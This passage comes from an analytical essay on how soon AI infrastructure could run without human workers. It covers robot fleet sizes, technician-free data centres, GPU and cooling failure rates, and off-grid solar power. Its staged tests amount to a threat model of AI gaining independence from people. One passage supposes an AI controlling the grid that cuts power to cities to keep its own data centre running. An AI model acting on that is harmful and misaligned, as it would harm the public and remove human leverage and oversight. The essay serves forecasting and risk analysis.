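He expects companies to have little reason to automate the last human tasks. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and it can do most of a job if a person brings it the parts. A company would then automate 95 to 99 percent of the work, hire people for the rest, and expand. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, thinks the remaining tasks are easier to automate than they look. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that factory work requires dexterity because people designed factories for workers with hands. A tool can be mounted directly on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need to grip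 it. This seems right for new factories, but less so for the millions of old poles and crawl spaces that nobody is going to rebuild soon.

Binder also argues that a few tasks machines can't do need not hold back growth. If people still have to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 can all work on that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that by then somebody will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks as well. In general, if people do a fraction *h* of the work, the same workforce can support 1/*h* times the output, so Lee's 1 percent would allow 100-fold growth.

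The reply assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks and move to where those tasks are. Even so, it is a good answer to the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent rapid growth. But AI would still depend on people. Suppose people still did 5 percent of the work in AI production, and all 2.65 million of them stayed on while production grew 20-fold. If they stopped work, an industry 20 times larger would stop too, so they would have at least as much leverage as they do now.

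If AI production stayed at its present size instead, it would need only about 130,000 people, and the other 2.5 million would be available to replace anyone who quit. A strike by one union would then achieve little, but a refusal by everybody would still be decisive. The number of workers is also a misleading sign of dependence during a boom. Binder thinks more people might take factory jobs at first because production would pay so well.

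### How many robots would replace them

Converting the number of workers into a number of robots requires three assumptions: how much of the work is physical, how many hours a day a robot works, and how fast it works compared with a person. This estimate assumes that 60 percent of the work is physical and that AI systems could do the rest without bodies. A robot that works 16 hours a day at half a person's speed does the equivalent of 2,920 human hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,900 hours a year, so the robot replaces about one and a half manual workers.

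Binder is more optimistic. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. The robot would have to work 1,000 hours at human speed in 42 days, without stopping for charging or repairs, and so do the work of more than four full-time employees. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| Work to replace | People | Fast robots (20 hours a day, human speed) | Middle case (16 hours, half speed) | Slow robots (8 hours, quarter speed) |
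|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest crew | 720,000 | 110,000 | 280,000 | 1.1 million |
| AI's share of today's jobs | 2.65 million | 400,000 | 1 million | 4 million |
| Whole power and chip sectors, plus AI's share of other work | 35 million | 5.5 million | 14 million | 55 million |

One million robots is a reasonable central estimate if AI can separate its own infrastructure from everyone else's, and 14 million if it can't. Both are well below the 100 million to one billion that Lee had in mind for replacing human labor generally. "Robots" includes driverless trucks, excavators and arms on rails as well as humanoids, and the estimates assume that together they can do every physical task.

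The robots would also have to repair each other. If that took a quarter of their working hours, the fleet would have to be a third larger, or about 1.4 million in the first case. Running the factories that make robots would take still more. The count of people leaves these factories out because AI doesn't depend on them today. Scattered sites would be easier to staff with robots than with people, because a robot can wait at a substation all year without changing shifts. At 10,000 robots a year, making the first million would take a century, so the date depends mostly on how quickly manufacturers can increase production.

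## Running a data center without technicians

Data centers employ roughly 600,000 of the people whose work keeps AI running. To pass the data-center stage, machines would have to replace the workers in one large data center for a year, while people elsewhere kept the electricity on. This should be easier than replacing miners or line crews, because data centers are indoors, with flat floors and long rows of similar equipment. But robots still can't do most of the work. The best-known data center to have run for years without technicians had no robots.

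### What technicians do

Many faults need no technician. When a GPU fails, its driver usually reports an error code, and software can respond by restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Ten produced error codes, and for all ten Nvidia prescribes a restart, reset or reboot. The share of failures that a restart can fix varies widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7 percent across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs.

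Other faults need hands, and many of these are in the network. Fiber-optic cables plug into transceivers, small devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), a team at Microsoft Research, describe in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* what technicians do when a link fails:

1. Pull out the transceiver, wait a few seconds and push it back in, which is called reseating and works surprisingly often.
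2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the cable, then inspect both for dirt. One cable may contain eight or more fibers, and each needs its own inspection.
3. Replace the transceiver, then the cable, which can mean laying new fiber above the racks.
4. Replace the network card or switch.

A repair usually takes days, or hours if it is urgent. It can also cause new faults, because a technician who moves one cable may disturb nearby cables.

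Technicians also reseat and replace circuit boards, memory and drives. They service the cooling system, test the generators and change the backup batteries. Much of this work is preventive. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that regular maintenance could avoid 30 to 40 percent of system timeouts caused by infrastructure failures.

Hong and colleagues adapted the levels that engineers use for driverless cars to measure how much of this work machines do:

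- **Level 0:** Technicians do everything by hand.
- **Level 1:** Technicians operate automated devices.
- **Level 2:** Machines do particular tasks while people supervise or control them remotely.
- **Level 3:** Machines do whole tasks from start to finish with little supervision.
- **Level 4:** Machines do every repair without supervision.

Even Level 4 falls slightly short of the data-center stage, because it allows people to oversee the work from elsewhere on the site. In 2024 the team was working between Levels 2 and 3. It thought a whole data center at Level 4 was many years away, but expected Levels 3 and 4 to be easier after reaching Level 2.

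### Robots at Meta and Microsoft

In August 2026 WIRED reported on robot trials at Meta, based on interviews with current and former workers. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes the report, Meta has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Each has two arms and swaps network cables. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that turns servers off and on. At the Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components. One of them is an arm on a kind of scissor lift, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*.

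The robots work under human supervision and are slower than technicians. Some stop to recharge. The technology site tbreak says people may also have to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. Meta's inventory robot, which is already in regular use, has a grayscale camera, so it can't distinguish a green status light from a red one.

One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could eliminate up to 80 percent of the work in some roles. Meta has not endorsed this figure or announced a timetable for wider use. Even if the estimate is right, somebody would still have to be on call for the rest. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

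Microsoft has shown that robots can do some of the harder cabling. According to *CRAFT*, a Microsoft web page about its data center robotics, one system removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 racks. In other experiments, one arm parted tangled cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm inserted a transceiver. Meta, however, has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. These accounts can both be true because one switch is a much easier test than a building full of live racks.

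Microsoft describes its success rate as high but gives no number. Even a robot that succeeded 99 percent of the time would fail at ten of every 1,000 cable swaps, and some of those failures would disconnect working machines. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) offers a way to measure success rates. A robot moves a cable to another port, or cleans a fiber and plugs it back in, and passes only if the cable is fully seated and no other cable is damaged or loose.

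| Work | What machines could do by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding faults and restarting software | Most cases, though some still take engineers days |
| Moving racks and tracking inventory | Regular use at several Meta sites |
| Turning servers off and on | Trials |
| Swapping cables and reseating parts | Supervised trials |
| Cleaning fiber | Microsoft prototype that calls a person if cleaning fails |
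| Laying new fiber | Outside the scope of Microsoft's 2024 prototypes |
| Servicing pumps, generators and batteries | Not among Meta's reported trials |

These machines don't need to look like people. Hong and colleagues prefer small, specialized robots because human fingers fit badly between densely packed cables and the top of a rack is hard to reach. Data centers may therefore not have to wait for good humanoids, but they will need a different machine for each kind of job.

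### Half of cloud data centers by 2025

Gartner (2021), a research firm, predicted that half of cloud data centers would use advanced robots with AI by 2025, making the centers 30 percent more efficient. Nobody seems to have published a count, but the forecast almost certainly failed. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (January 2026) still put inspection robots one to two years away from use in working data centers, and robots for simple manual tasks two to four years away.

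Gartner's forecast would look somewhat better under a loose definition. Robot dogs now patrol some sites, and Fortune (2026) reports that data center companies also want them for inspections and mapping, but they can't fix a leak they find. Gartner's own examples were destroying old drives, measuring temperatures, checking license plates and using AI software to manage cloud services. None of these is a repair, so the forecast could have come true without robots repairing any servers.

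Gartner also expected robots to relieve a shortage of staff. Five years later, more than half of the operators in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) had trouble finding qualified candidates. Companies therefore have a reason to buy repair robots, so adoption is probably slow because the robots aren't capable enough yet.

### How fast the chips would fail

Suppose the technicians left and no robots replaced them. The newest large failure log comes from Meta. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the yearly number of interruptions per GPU is

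2.3 ÷ 1,000 × 365 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.105.

Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 31.5 percent of the interruptions, or about 3.3 faults per 100 GPUs a year. If every such fault destroyed a GPU, the share still working after *t* years would be (1 − 0.033)^*t*, which is 97 percent after one year, 90 percent after three and 85 percent after five.

The true rate could be much higher. Salpekar and colleagues also say that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as many per GPU. With the same mix of causes, the yearly rate would be about 9 percent. Meta's older log from training Llama 3 suggests a similar rate, about 8 percent a year. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs during that training, and attributes 47 percent of them to GPUs, their connections and their memory. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware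 failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor.

But an interruption is often not a permanent loss, as the ten coded failures on Lablup's cluster show. Old GPUs can also stay useful. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, released in 2018, and served language models on it for a year. They stress-tested the GPUs beforehand, rejected the weak ones and provided 10 percent more GPUs than they needed.

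| Assumption | Yearly loss | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU in 128, as in the second-hand cluster | 0.8% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Meta's rate at 32,000 GPUs | 3.3% | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| Meta's rate at 100,000 GPUs | 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| IBM's lower rate, with every failure permanent | 22% | 78% | 48% | 30% |

The second row is a reasonable central estimate. It counts some faults that a reset would clear but leaves out failures elsewhere in the server that could make working GPUs unusable. All four rows assume a constant failure rate, so they will be too optimistic if old parts fail faster. The second-hand V100s are mildly reassuring about this. Cao and colleagues note that data centers typically retire GPUs after about three years to make way for newer ones, so a GPU can physically last much longer than its time in service.

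An AI would also need software that keeps working when hardware fails. If 3.3 percent of GPUs failed each year, only 26 percent of eight-GPU servers would have all eight working after five years, so the AI would have to keep using servers with failed GPUs. It would also have to find unreliable servers and switch them off. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. An AI could probably solve both problems, since neither requires physical work.

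### Pumps, breakers and switches

Most of the GPUs would probably outlast the equipment around them. Cooling is the most urgent concern. Racks of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips draw about 120 to 140 kilowatts and can't run without liquid cooling, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026). At 130 kilowatts, a rack gives off enough heat to warm a ton of copper by one degree Celsius about every three seconds. If the coolant stopped flowing, the rack would have to shut down within minutes, even if every chip still worked.

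Data Center Dynamics reports that in 2023 a dip in the grid's voltage tripped the cooling units at a Microsoft data center in Australia, and the building began to heat up. Staff had to restart the units on site, but there were too few of them there to do it, so an automated system shut down servers to protect them from the heat.

Cooling caused just two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's log, but people were maintaining the cooling system throughout. Without them, backup equipment would fail and nobody would replace it. Suppose a cooling system has three pumps and needs two, and each pump has a 10 percent chance of breaking down in any year. With prompt repairs, two pumps would almost never be broken at once. Without repairs, if *p* is the chance that a given pump still works, the chance that at least two do is

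*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The chance that one such system still works is 97 percent after one year, 82 percent after three and 63 percent after five. If the building depends on five such systems, for pumping, chilling, power distribution and so on, and stops when any of them fails, the chance that it is still running falls to 87 percent after one year, 37 percent after three and 10 percent after five. The numbers are invented, but they show how a building could have 85 percent of its GPUs working and no way to use them. A large site with separate systems for each hall would lose the use of its GPUs one hall at a time.

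Electrical equipment has similar weaknesses. Breakers trip, backup batteries age even when idle, and a generator that nobody has tested may not start.

The internal network would probably decline more slowly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba data showing that 0.051 percent of the switches connecting racks to the network had a critical error or crashed each month, or about 3 percent over five years. A failed switch can cut off every server that relies on it, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches. The fiber entering the building is more exposed, and one break could isolate the whole site if it had no second route.

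### Sealing the building

Instead of repairing equipment, an operator can install more than necessary and let some of it fail. In 2018, Microsoft sank a container of 855 servers about 35 meters deep off Scotland's Orkney Islands for Project Natick. All About Industries reports that it stayed there for 25 months and eight days, with no possibility of repair. Six of the servers failed, or 0.7 percent. TechRadar reports that eight of 135 servers failed in a comparison group on land, or 5.9 percent.

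Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. According to Fortune (2020), the team suspected that it arose because the container held dry nitrogen instead of corrosive oxygen and because no people were inside to bump into things. If the second explanation is right, technicians cause some of the failures they are there to repair. The project's leader, Ben Cutler, judged the design by its cost. A sealed data center can still be worthwhile if it loses servers slowly enough.

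The same reasoning applies to GPUs. If 3.3 percent failed each year, a company that installed 18 percent more GPUs than it needed would still have enough after five years. It could also duplicate the pumps and power equipment. Sealed data centers could therefore let AI run without technicians even if robotics advances slowly. AI would still need new chips, and somebody would eventually have to replace the whole container.

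Natick's results may not carry over to today's AI hardware. Its servers were from 2018, cold seawater surrounded them, and their electricity came from shore. Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who leads its cloud operations, said the underwater data center had worked but the company was not building any more.

### What would count as passing

The data-center stage requires machines to replace every failed part, so a sealed data center would fail it even if it lost almost no capacity. A better test would measure computing capacity and include deliberate faults. Without the faults, a data center where nobody repaired anything might appear to do well, because 97 percent of its GPUs could still be working after a year if the cooling and power happened not to fail.

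Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into training jobs to test a diagnostic tool, which identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Inspectors could similarly prepare physical faults before the doors closed, such as a valve that would leak or a breaker that would trip, and trigger them without warning.

The robots can break down too. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes that robots in space repair one another, with people stepping in only after every other method has failed. If four robots are each available 95 percent of the time and any two can do the work, enough robots will be available 99.95 percent of the time. This assumes that the robots break down independently, but a software bug could disable all four at once.

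A company would pass the data-center stage if it met all of these conditions:

- The site has at least 10,000 GPUs, most of them in liquid-cooled racks.
- For a year people stay out and give no remote help. Electricity, water and a network connection may come from outside, but all spare parts are in the building from the first day.
- Inspectors trigger at least one serious fault each in cooling, power distribution and the network. If the site uses robots, they also disable every robot of one type at the same time.
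- The site recovers from each fault within a week and ends the year with at least 95 percent of its original computing capacity.
- The remaining spares and backup equipment would last another year at the same rate of use.

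## Keeping the power on without operators or repair crews

Even a data center that passed this test would stop if people no longer ran the grid. To reach the power stage, machines would have to take over that work too, much of which is done outside power plants. The Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* counts 192,000 workers in utility electricity generation in 2025, compared with 457,000 at the utilities that run power lines and local gas pipes. Construction companies employ another 555,000 people on power lines, pipelines and related projects.

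A data center with its own solar panels and batteries could do without nearly all of these workers. This is probably the quickest way for AI to stop depending on people for electricity, though it is expensive.

### How many people each kind of plant needs

The table shows roughly how many people work at each kind of plant for every 1,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity, about the size of one large nuclear reactor. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes software keeps supply and demand balanced. On a large grid, that balance would not last long.

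| Power source | Workers per 1,000 MW | Main work on site | Fuel deliveries | Running time if people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | 20–40 | Cleaning panels, replacing electronics, cutting weeds | None | Years, with falling output |
| Wind | 65 | Resetting and repairing turbines, changing oil | None | Months to two years for most turbines |
| Hydro | 60–190 | Clearing debris, maintaining gates and turbines | None | Months to several years |
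| Gas and coal | 120–150 | Inspections, water treatment, overhauls | Constant | Days, perhaps weeks |
| Nuclear | 450–550 | Operation, inspection, security, refueling | Every 18 to 24 months | Days to months |

The job counts behind these figures are official numbers for 2014, from Occupational Health & Safety's *Electric Power Generation Employment Down 42 Percent 2001-2014* (2015), and for 2011, from Lightcast's *Electric Power Generation*. Except for wind and solar, the table divides them by the capacity at the end of 2025, from Tillmann's *America's Electricity Generation Capacity* (2026). The difference in dates matters less than it seems because the country has built few reactors or dams since then, and since 2017 new gas plants have nearly matched the coal plants that closed. The hydro range is wide because the count fell from 19,833 in 2011 to 5,821 in 2014. The later count probably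 leaves out government-owned dams. For wind, the table uses the 3,018 workers in 2011 and the roughly 47,000 MW of turbines running then. The solar industry was tiny in 2011, so the solar figure is based on an assumed one technician for every 25 to 50 MW.

Solar's staffing advantage is smaller per unit of electricity, because panels produce about a quarter of their capacity on average, while reactors produce about 90 percent. Nuclear power still takes roughly four to seven times as many people as solar to produce the same amount of electricity.

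Gas plants also depend on people elsewhere who keep wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors working, and most gas plants store little or no fuel. The Department of Energy counts 405,000 people extracting oil, gas, coal and nuclear fuel, although only some of that fuel goes to power stations. Operators already run many dams and wind farms from distant control rooms, but they still send crews when something breaks.

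Nuclear plants have the strictest staffing rules. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a site with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift, with someone licensed at the controls at all times. The US nuclear regulator's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) dates this minimum to 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident. Before that, the law required only one person at the controls and a senior operator on call. The guidance also mentions a standard of enough licensed staff for five rotating shifts, which comes to 20 people for one reactor. That is about 4 percent of the 500 or so people who work at a 1,000 MW plant, so automating the control room would still leave nearly all of the plant's work to people.

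New American nuclear rules, known as Part 53, allow more automation. Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes a category of plants designed to handle accidents without relying on human action. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* says the rules allow smaller crews and remote operation, and K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that plants may adjust their output to demand automatically, which the older rules forbid. But even at these plants, people must monitor the reactor continually and be able to send maintenance staff promptly, according to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. A reactor that can handle accidents on its own may also not run for long without people, because the safe response to most serious faults is to shut down.

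### Why the grid would fail before its plants

A grid's supply has to match demand from second to second. When supply falls short, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, but control-room staff deal with larger ones by starting more plants, rerouting power or cutting off some customers. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, a standard for the North American grid, requires these staff to be certified. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a standard requiring emergency training for all of them.

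AI could probably do the operators' work long before robots could repair a power line, since that work consists mostly of reading data and sending commands. Certification rules might delay the use of AI, but they would no longer matter if people vanished. Physical damage would be harder to deal with than operating the grid.

Protective devices called relays disconnect a line or generator when the current, voltage or frequency becomes dangerous. This protects the equipment but pushes more power onto the remaining lines, which may then disconnect too. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and a software fault left the control room unaware of the problem. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. More than 500 generating units shut down, although most of the plants were undamaged.

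Operators usually run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one major component. After a loss, they adjust the power flows so that the grid could survive another. Suppose a region has 1,000 major lines, and each develops a fault that needs a repair crew once every five years. That makes 200 faults a year, or about one every two days. Most would be too far apart to cause a blackout together, and AI could reroute power around many of them. But without crews the broken lines would accumulate, and one bad storm could break dozens in a night. Within a few years, trees would also grow into other lines.

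A blackout would be hard to reverse. Most large plants need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can start. Grid operators begin with the few plants that can start alone, often hydro, and reconnect lines and customers in small steps to keep supply and demand matched. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, they recovered in less than a day with help from hydro plants and from connections to France and Morocco. A grid whose neighbors had also failed could not draw power from them, and if its switches had lost backup battery power, someone would have to operate the switches by hand.

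An AI that controlled the grid's switches might do better to abandon most of the grid. If people were gone, it would have no reason to power their cities and could try to keep one data center connected to one dam. A short line would break much less often than a whole network, but a single fallen tree could still cut it, so a power supply on the same site is safer.

### A 100-megawatt site in the desert

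Companies already have commercial reasons to build data centers with their own power. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that new American power sources now wait five years or more for a grid connection. It also describes an off-grid solar and battery system that the AI company Crusoe built with two partners to power smaller data centers. FFD Power is installing another off-grid solar and battery system in southern Nevada for a cryptocurrency-mining company, according to pv magazine's *Off-grid and on-site* (2026). *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) compares panels and batteries to the microprocessors that transformed computing in the 1980s, since all are cheap, mass-produced parts that builders can combine in huge numbers.

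Many proposed systems also include gas generators. North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* combines them with solar panels and batteries, but the generators would make the system depend on fuel deliveries again. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) adds hydrogen to panels and batteries because sunshine varies with the seasons. The example below uses only panels and batteries, but more of both.

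Imagine a desert data center that draws a steady 100 MW, including cooling, or 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. In December, the panels might power it directly for eight hours, leaving the batteries to supply 1,600 MWh for the other sixteen. If the batteries return 88 percent of the energy put into them, the panels have to produce

800 + 1,600 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 2,620 MWh a day.

Each megawatt of panels produces 4 MWh on an average December day, so the site needs 655 MW of panels. It has 750 MW, or about 1.25 million panels, to allow for dust. Its 3,000 MWh of batteries could power everything for 30 hours, so the site would have to switch off some chips if several days in a row were cloudy.

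Now suppose that everyone left and no machine repaired anything. Three things would slowly reduce the supply:

- **Dust.** Uncleaned panels might lose 10 percent of their December output. They would lose more in a dry summer, but by then they would be producing about twice as much as the site could use.
- **Inverter failures.** Inverters convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses. The site has about 3,000, and 5 percent fail each year. The panels themselves lose another 0.5 percent of their output a year.
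- **Battery aging.** The batteries lose 2.5 percent of their capacity each year, and 3 percent of the containers that hold them fail, often because a cooling pump or fan has stopped.

| Years without people | Share of December demand met | Hours the batteries could power the full site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30 |
| 1 | 97% | 28 |
| 3 | 87% | 25 |
| 5 | 78% | 23 |
| 10 | 59% | 17 |

These failure rates are assumptions, but the result would still hold if they were moderately different. After five years, about 85 percent of the site's GPUs might still be working, and the site could meet 78 percent of December demand. In June, it could still run at full power after ten years. The data center's own cooling would probably fail first.

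The table leaves out failures that could stop everything at once, such as a fire spreading between batteries or the loss of the only main transformer. Dividing the site into ten separate blocks, each with its own transformer and controls, would limit most of these failures to a tenth of the supply.

Repairing the site would not take much work either. About 150 inverters would fail each year, or three a week. If each battery container held 5 MWh, the site would have 600 of them, and 18 would fail each year. Replacing every container after 15 years would add 40 replacements a year. A few specialized machines could keep up with this, especially if the inverters had simple plugs that a robot arm could reach. But the machines would need somebody to supply the spares, and the factories that make new batteries and inverters also employ people.

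### Robots that build and inspect

Robots have made more progress in building solar farms than in repairing power lines. Robotics 24/7's *Maximo completes 100-megawatt robotic solar installation* describes how four robots and their crews installed 100 MW of panels in California. The crews placed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. At that speed, mounting alone for the 1.25 million panels in the example would take about 52,000 hours of human work, or 27 people for a year, compared with more than 50 people at the usual rate.

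AES, the power company that developed Maximo, says the robot automates all the mechanical work of installing a solar panel. The version The Robot Report described still needed a tractor to tow it, and its sensors had to keep track of the crew around it.

In October 2026, Australia's renewable energy agency, ARENA, announced up to AU$32.3 million for two companies to build robots in Australia (*Australian-made PV installation and piling robots moving towards commercial-scale production*, 2026). One kind of robot installs solar panels and the other drives the foundation piles that support them (Hill, *Solar robotics innovators win Arena funding to build manufacturing plants*, 2026). ARENA still sees a "long way to go" in cutting construction costs (Vorrath, *Playing catch-up*, 2026).

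Robots for maintenance are at an earlier stage. ARENA is also spending AU$25 million on a three-year program to test construction and operations technology at solar sites, according to Heynes (2026), in *Australia's ARENA backs AU$25 million Lightspeed trial to cut construction costs*. One of the machines is an autonomous robot that inspects panels but can't replace broken ones. It will be used in Australia for the first time in the program, according to Vorrath (2026), in *Electric, autonomous solar robots put to real-world test in new Arena-backed trial*.

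The same is true of the drones that utilities use to inspect power lines and the four-legged robots that patrol some power plants. People still cut back trees, restring fallen lines and replace transformers. After a storm, they may also have to clear a road to reach the damage, which makes this work some of the hardest in the power industry to automate.

### The earliest date and its price

Solar with batteries gives the earliest date for the power stage. By about 2030, a company could probably run a site like the one in the example for a year without people. This would be possible even on a long robotics timeline, because spare capacity can replace most repairs. A regional grid needs robots that can repair storm damage, so it probably couldn't pass this stage before the mid-2030s on a short timeline or the late 2040s on a long one.

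A single site with its own supply would have what a test of a regional grid is meant to measure, a source of electricity that keeps working after the people who built it are gone, though it technically wouldn't pass that test. A fair test for such a site would last through a winter and include deliberately making a transformer fail.

Solar panels and batteries are an expensive choice. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) finds that a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses its waste heat to generate more electricity, outperforms them as an on-site supply. At $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the example's equipment would cost $1.35 billion. A 100 MW gas plant at $2,500 per kilowatt would cost $250 million, plus fuel. The difference is less significant relative to the several billion dollars it takes to build a 100 MW data center and fill it with AI chips. An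 owner who cared mainly about independence might pay it, but one who cared about profit would usually choose gas if turbines and a pipeline were available.

The site would cover about 15 square kilometers. Today's AI chips draw about 30,000 MW in total, and supplying them all this way would take 225,000 MW of panels. Tillmann reports that the United States added nearly 30,000 MW of solar in 2025. At that rate, the country would need seven and a half years to build enough panels, though machines might eventually build much faster. By 2030, a few data centers could have power without people while most AI still depended on the grid. Chip factories and mines would also need their own power supplies, unless robots had learned to repair the grid by then.

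## When robots could do the work, and when there would be enough of them

Most of the physical work behind AI, such as repairing a storm-damaged grid, will take much better robots than any company sells today. A forecast needs to estimate both when a robot can first do most manual industrial work and when there will be enough robots to replace the human workers. These dates could be far apart. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave the example of Waymo, which has working driverless cars but will still need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them before most taxis are driverless.

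### Control or bodies

Cotra and Binder think today's humanoids do little useful work mainly because AI systems can't yet control them well enough, while Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks think the robots' bodies aren't good enough. Who is right affects both when robots could do the work and when there would be enough of them. If control is the problem, a software update could one day make robots already in use capable, and AI might have a large fleet almost at once. If the bodies are the problem, manufacturers will have to build a new fleet.

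If a skilled operator can do a job by controlling a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used other remote-controlled machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. He also mentions amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

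These examples show that a lot of skilled work doesn't require anything like a human hand, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary industrial jobs. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't go, so the operators didn't have to match the speed or cost of a factory worker. An amputee with a hook can also feel forces through the arm and shoulder.

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba and several industrial robots, makes the most detailed case against today's robot bodies and how companies train them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that machine learning has succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record each of them and which parts of the signal mattered. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors,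 roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks therefore expects companies that train robots on videos of people's hands to fail, because the videos leave out most of what the people feel.

Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, but she did light the match. Many employers would have no use for a robot that took four times as long as a person, but an AI that needed work done could use more robots. The experiment may understate the difficulty for robots, though, since the woman had a lifetime of practice and could still feel the rest of her hand. Brooks also thinks robots trained in the current ways won't learn the tasks at all, and he told a reader that his objection had nothing to do with speed.

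Another reader suggested that robots could make up for poor touch with infrared, ultrasonic and other sensors. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. So a company that added the right sensors and found a way to gather data from them could avoid his main objection without building an artificial human hand.

Durability may be a harder problem. Lee says a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work, so most robot hands are still two-fingered grippers, a type that dates from the 1960s.

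Price seems less important. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Brooks doubts that humanoids can keep getting cheaper as computers did. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he thinks the price of machines that move real loads could fall perhaps fourfold at most. But robots may not need to get any cheaper. A $20,000 robot that lasts four years costs $5,000 a year, plus power and repairs. If it lasted only a month, it would cost $240,000 a year, far more than most workers cost.

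Lee agrees that robots wouldn't need to be good at everything. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps once existing machines had bigger knobs.

### The robots of autumn 2026

The best recent test of robot control comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. On September 17, 2026, it published results for Helix 2.5, an AI model that controls its Figure 03 robot. The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco that the robot had never entered and had it tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robot completed 56 percent of the trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

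According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and any trial in which a person stepped in for safety counted as a failure. Figure had trained the model on the same three tasks, but in other places and with other objects, so the test measured generalization, the ability to use a skill in a new setting. *π0.5* (2025), from another robotics company, Physical Intelligence, had called generalization the field's biggest challenge, ahead of agility and dexterity.

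Figure also tested a version of the model that had skipped the first stage of training, which used recordings of people doing everyday activities. This version succeeded in only 9 percent of trials. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the full model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56 percent) and that both versions used the same hardware. So better training alone raised the success rate sixfold, and poor control must have caused most of the weaker version's failures.

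腾讯科技 reports that Figure is collecting more data of this kind, at a rate of about 35 minutes of recordings every second. That is as much as 2,100 people could make by recording without a break. The company has also committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training its models, so it has the money to fix a shortage of data if that is what has been holding robots back.

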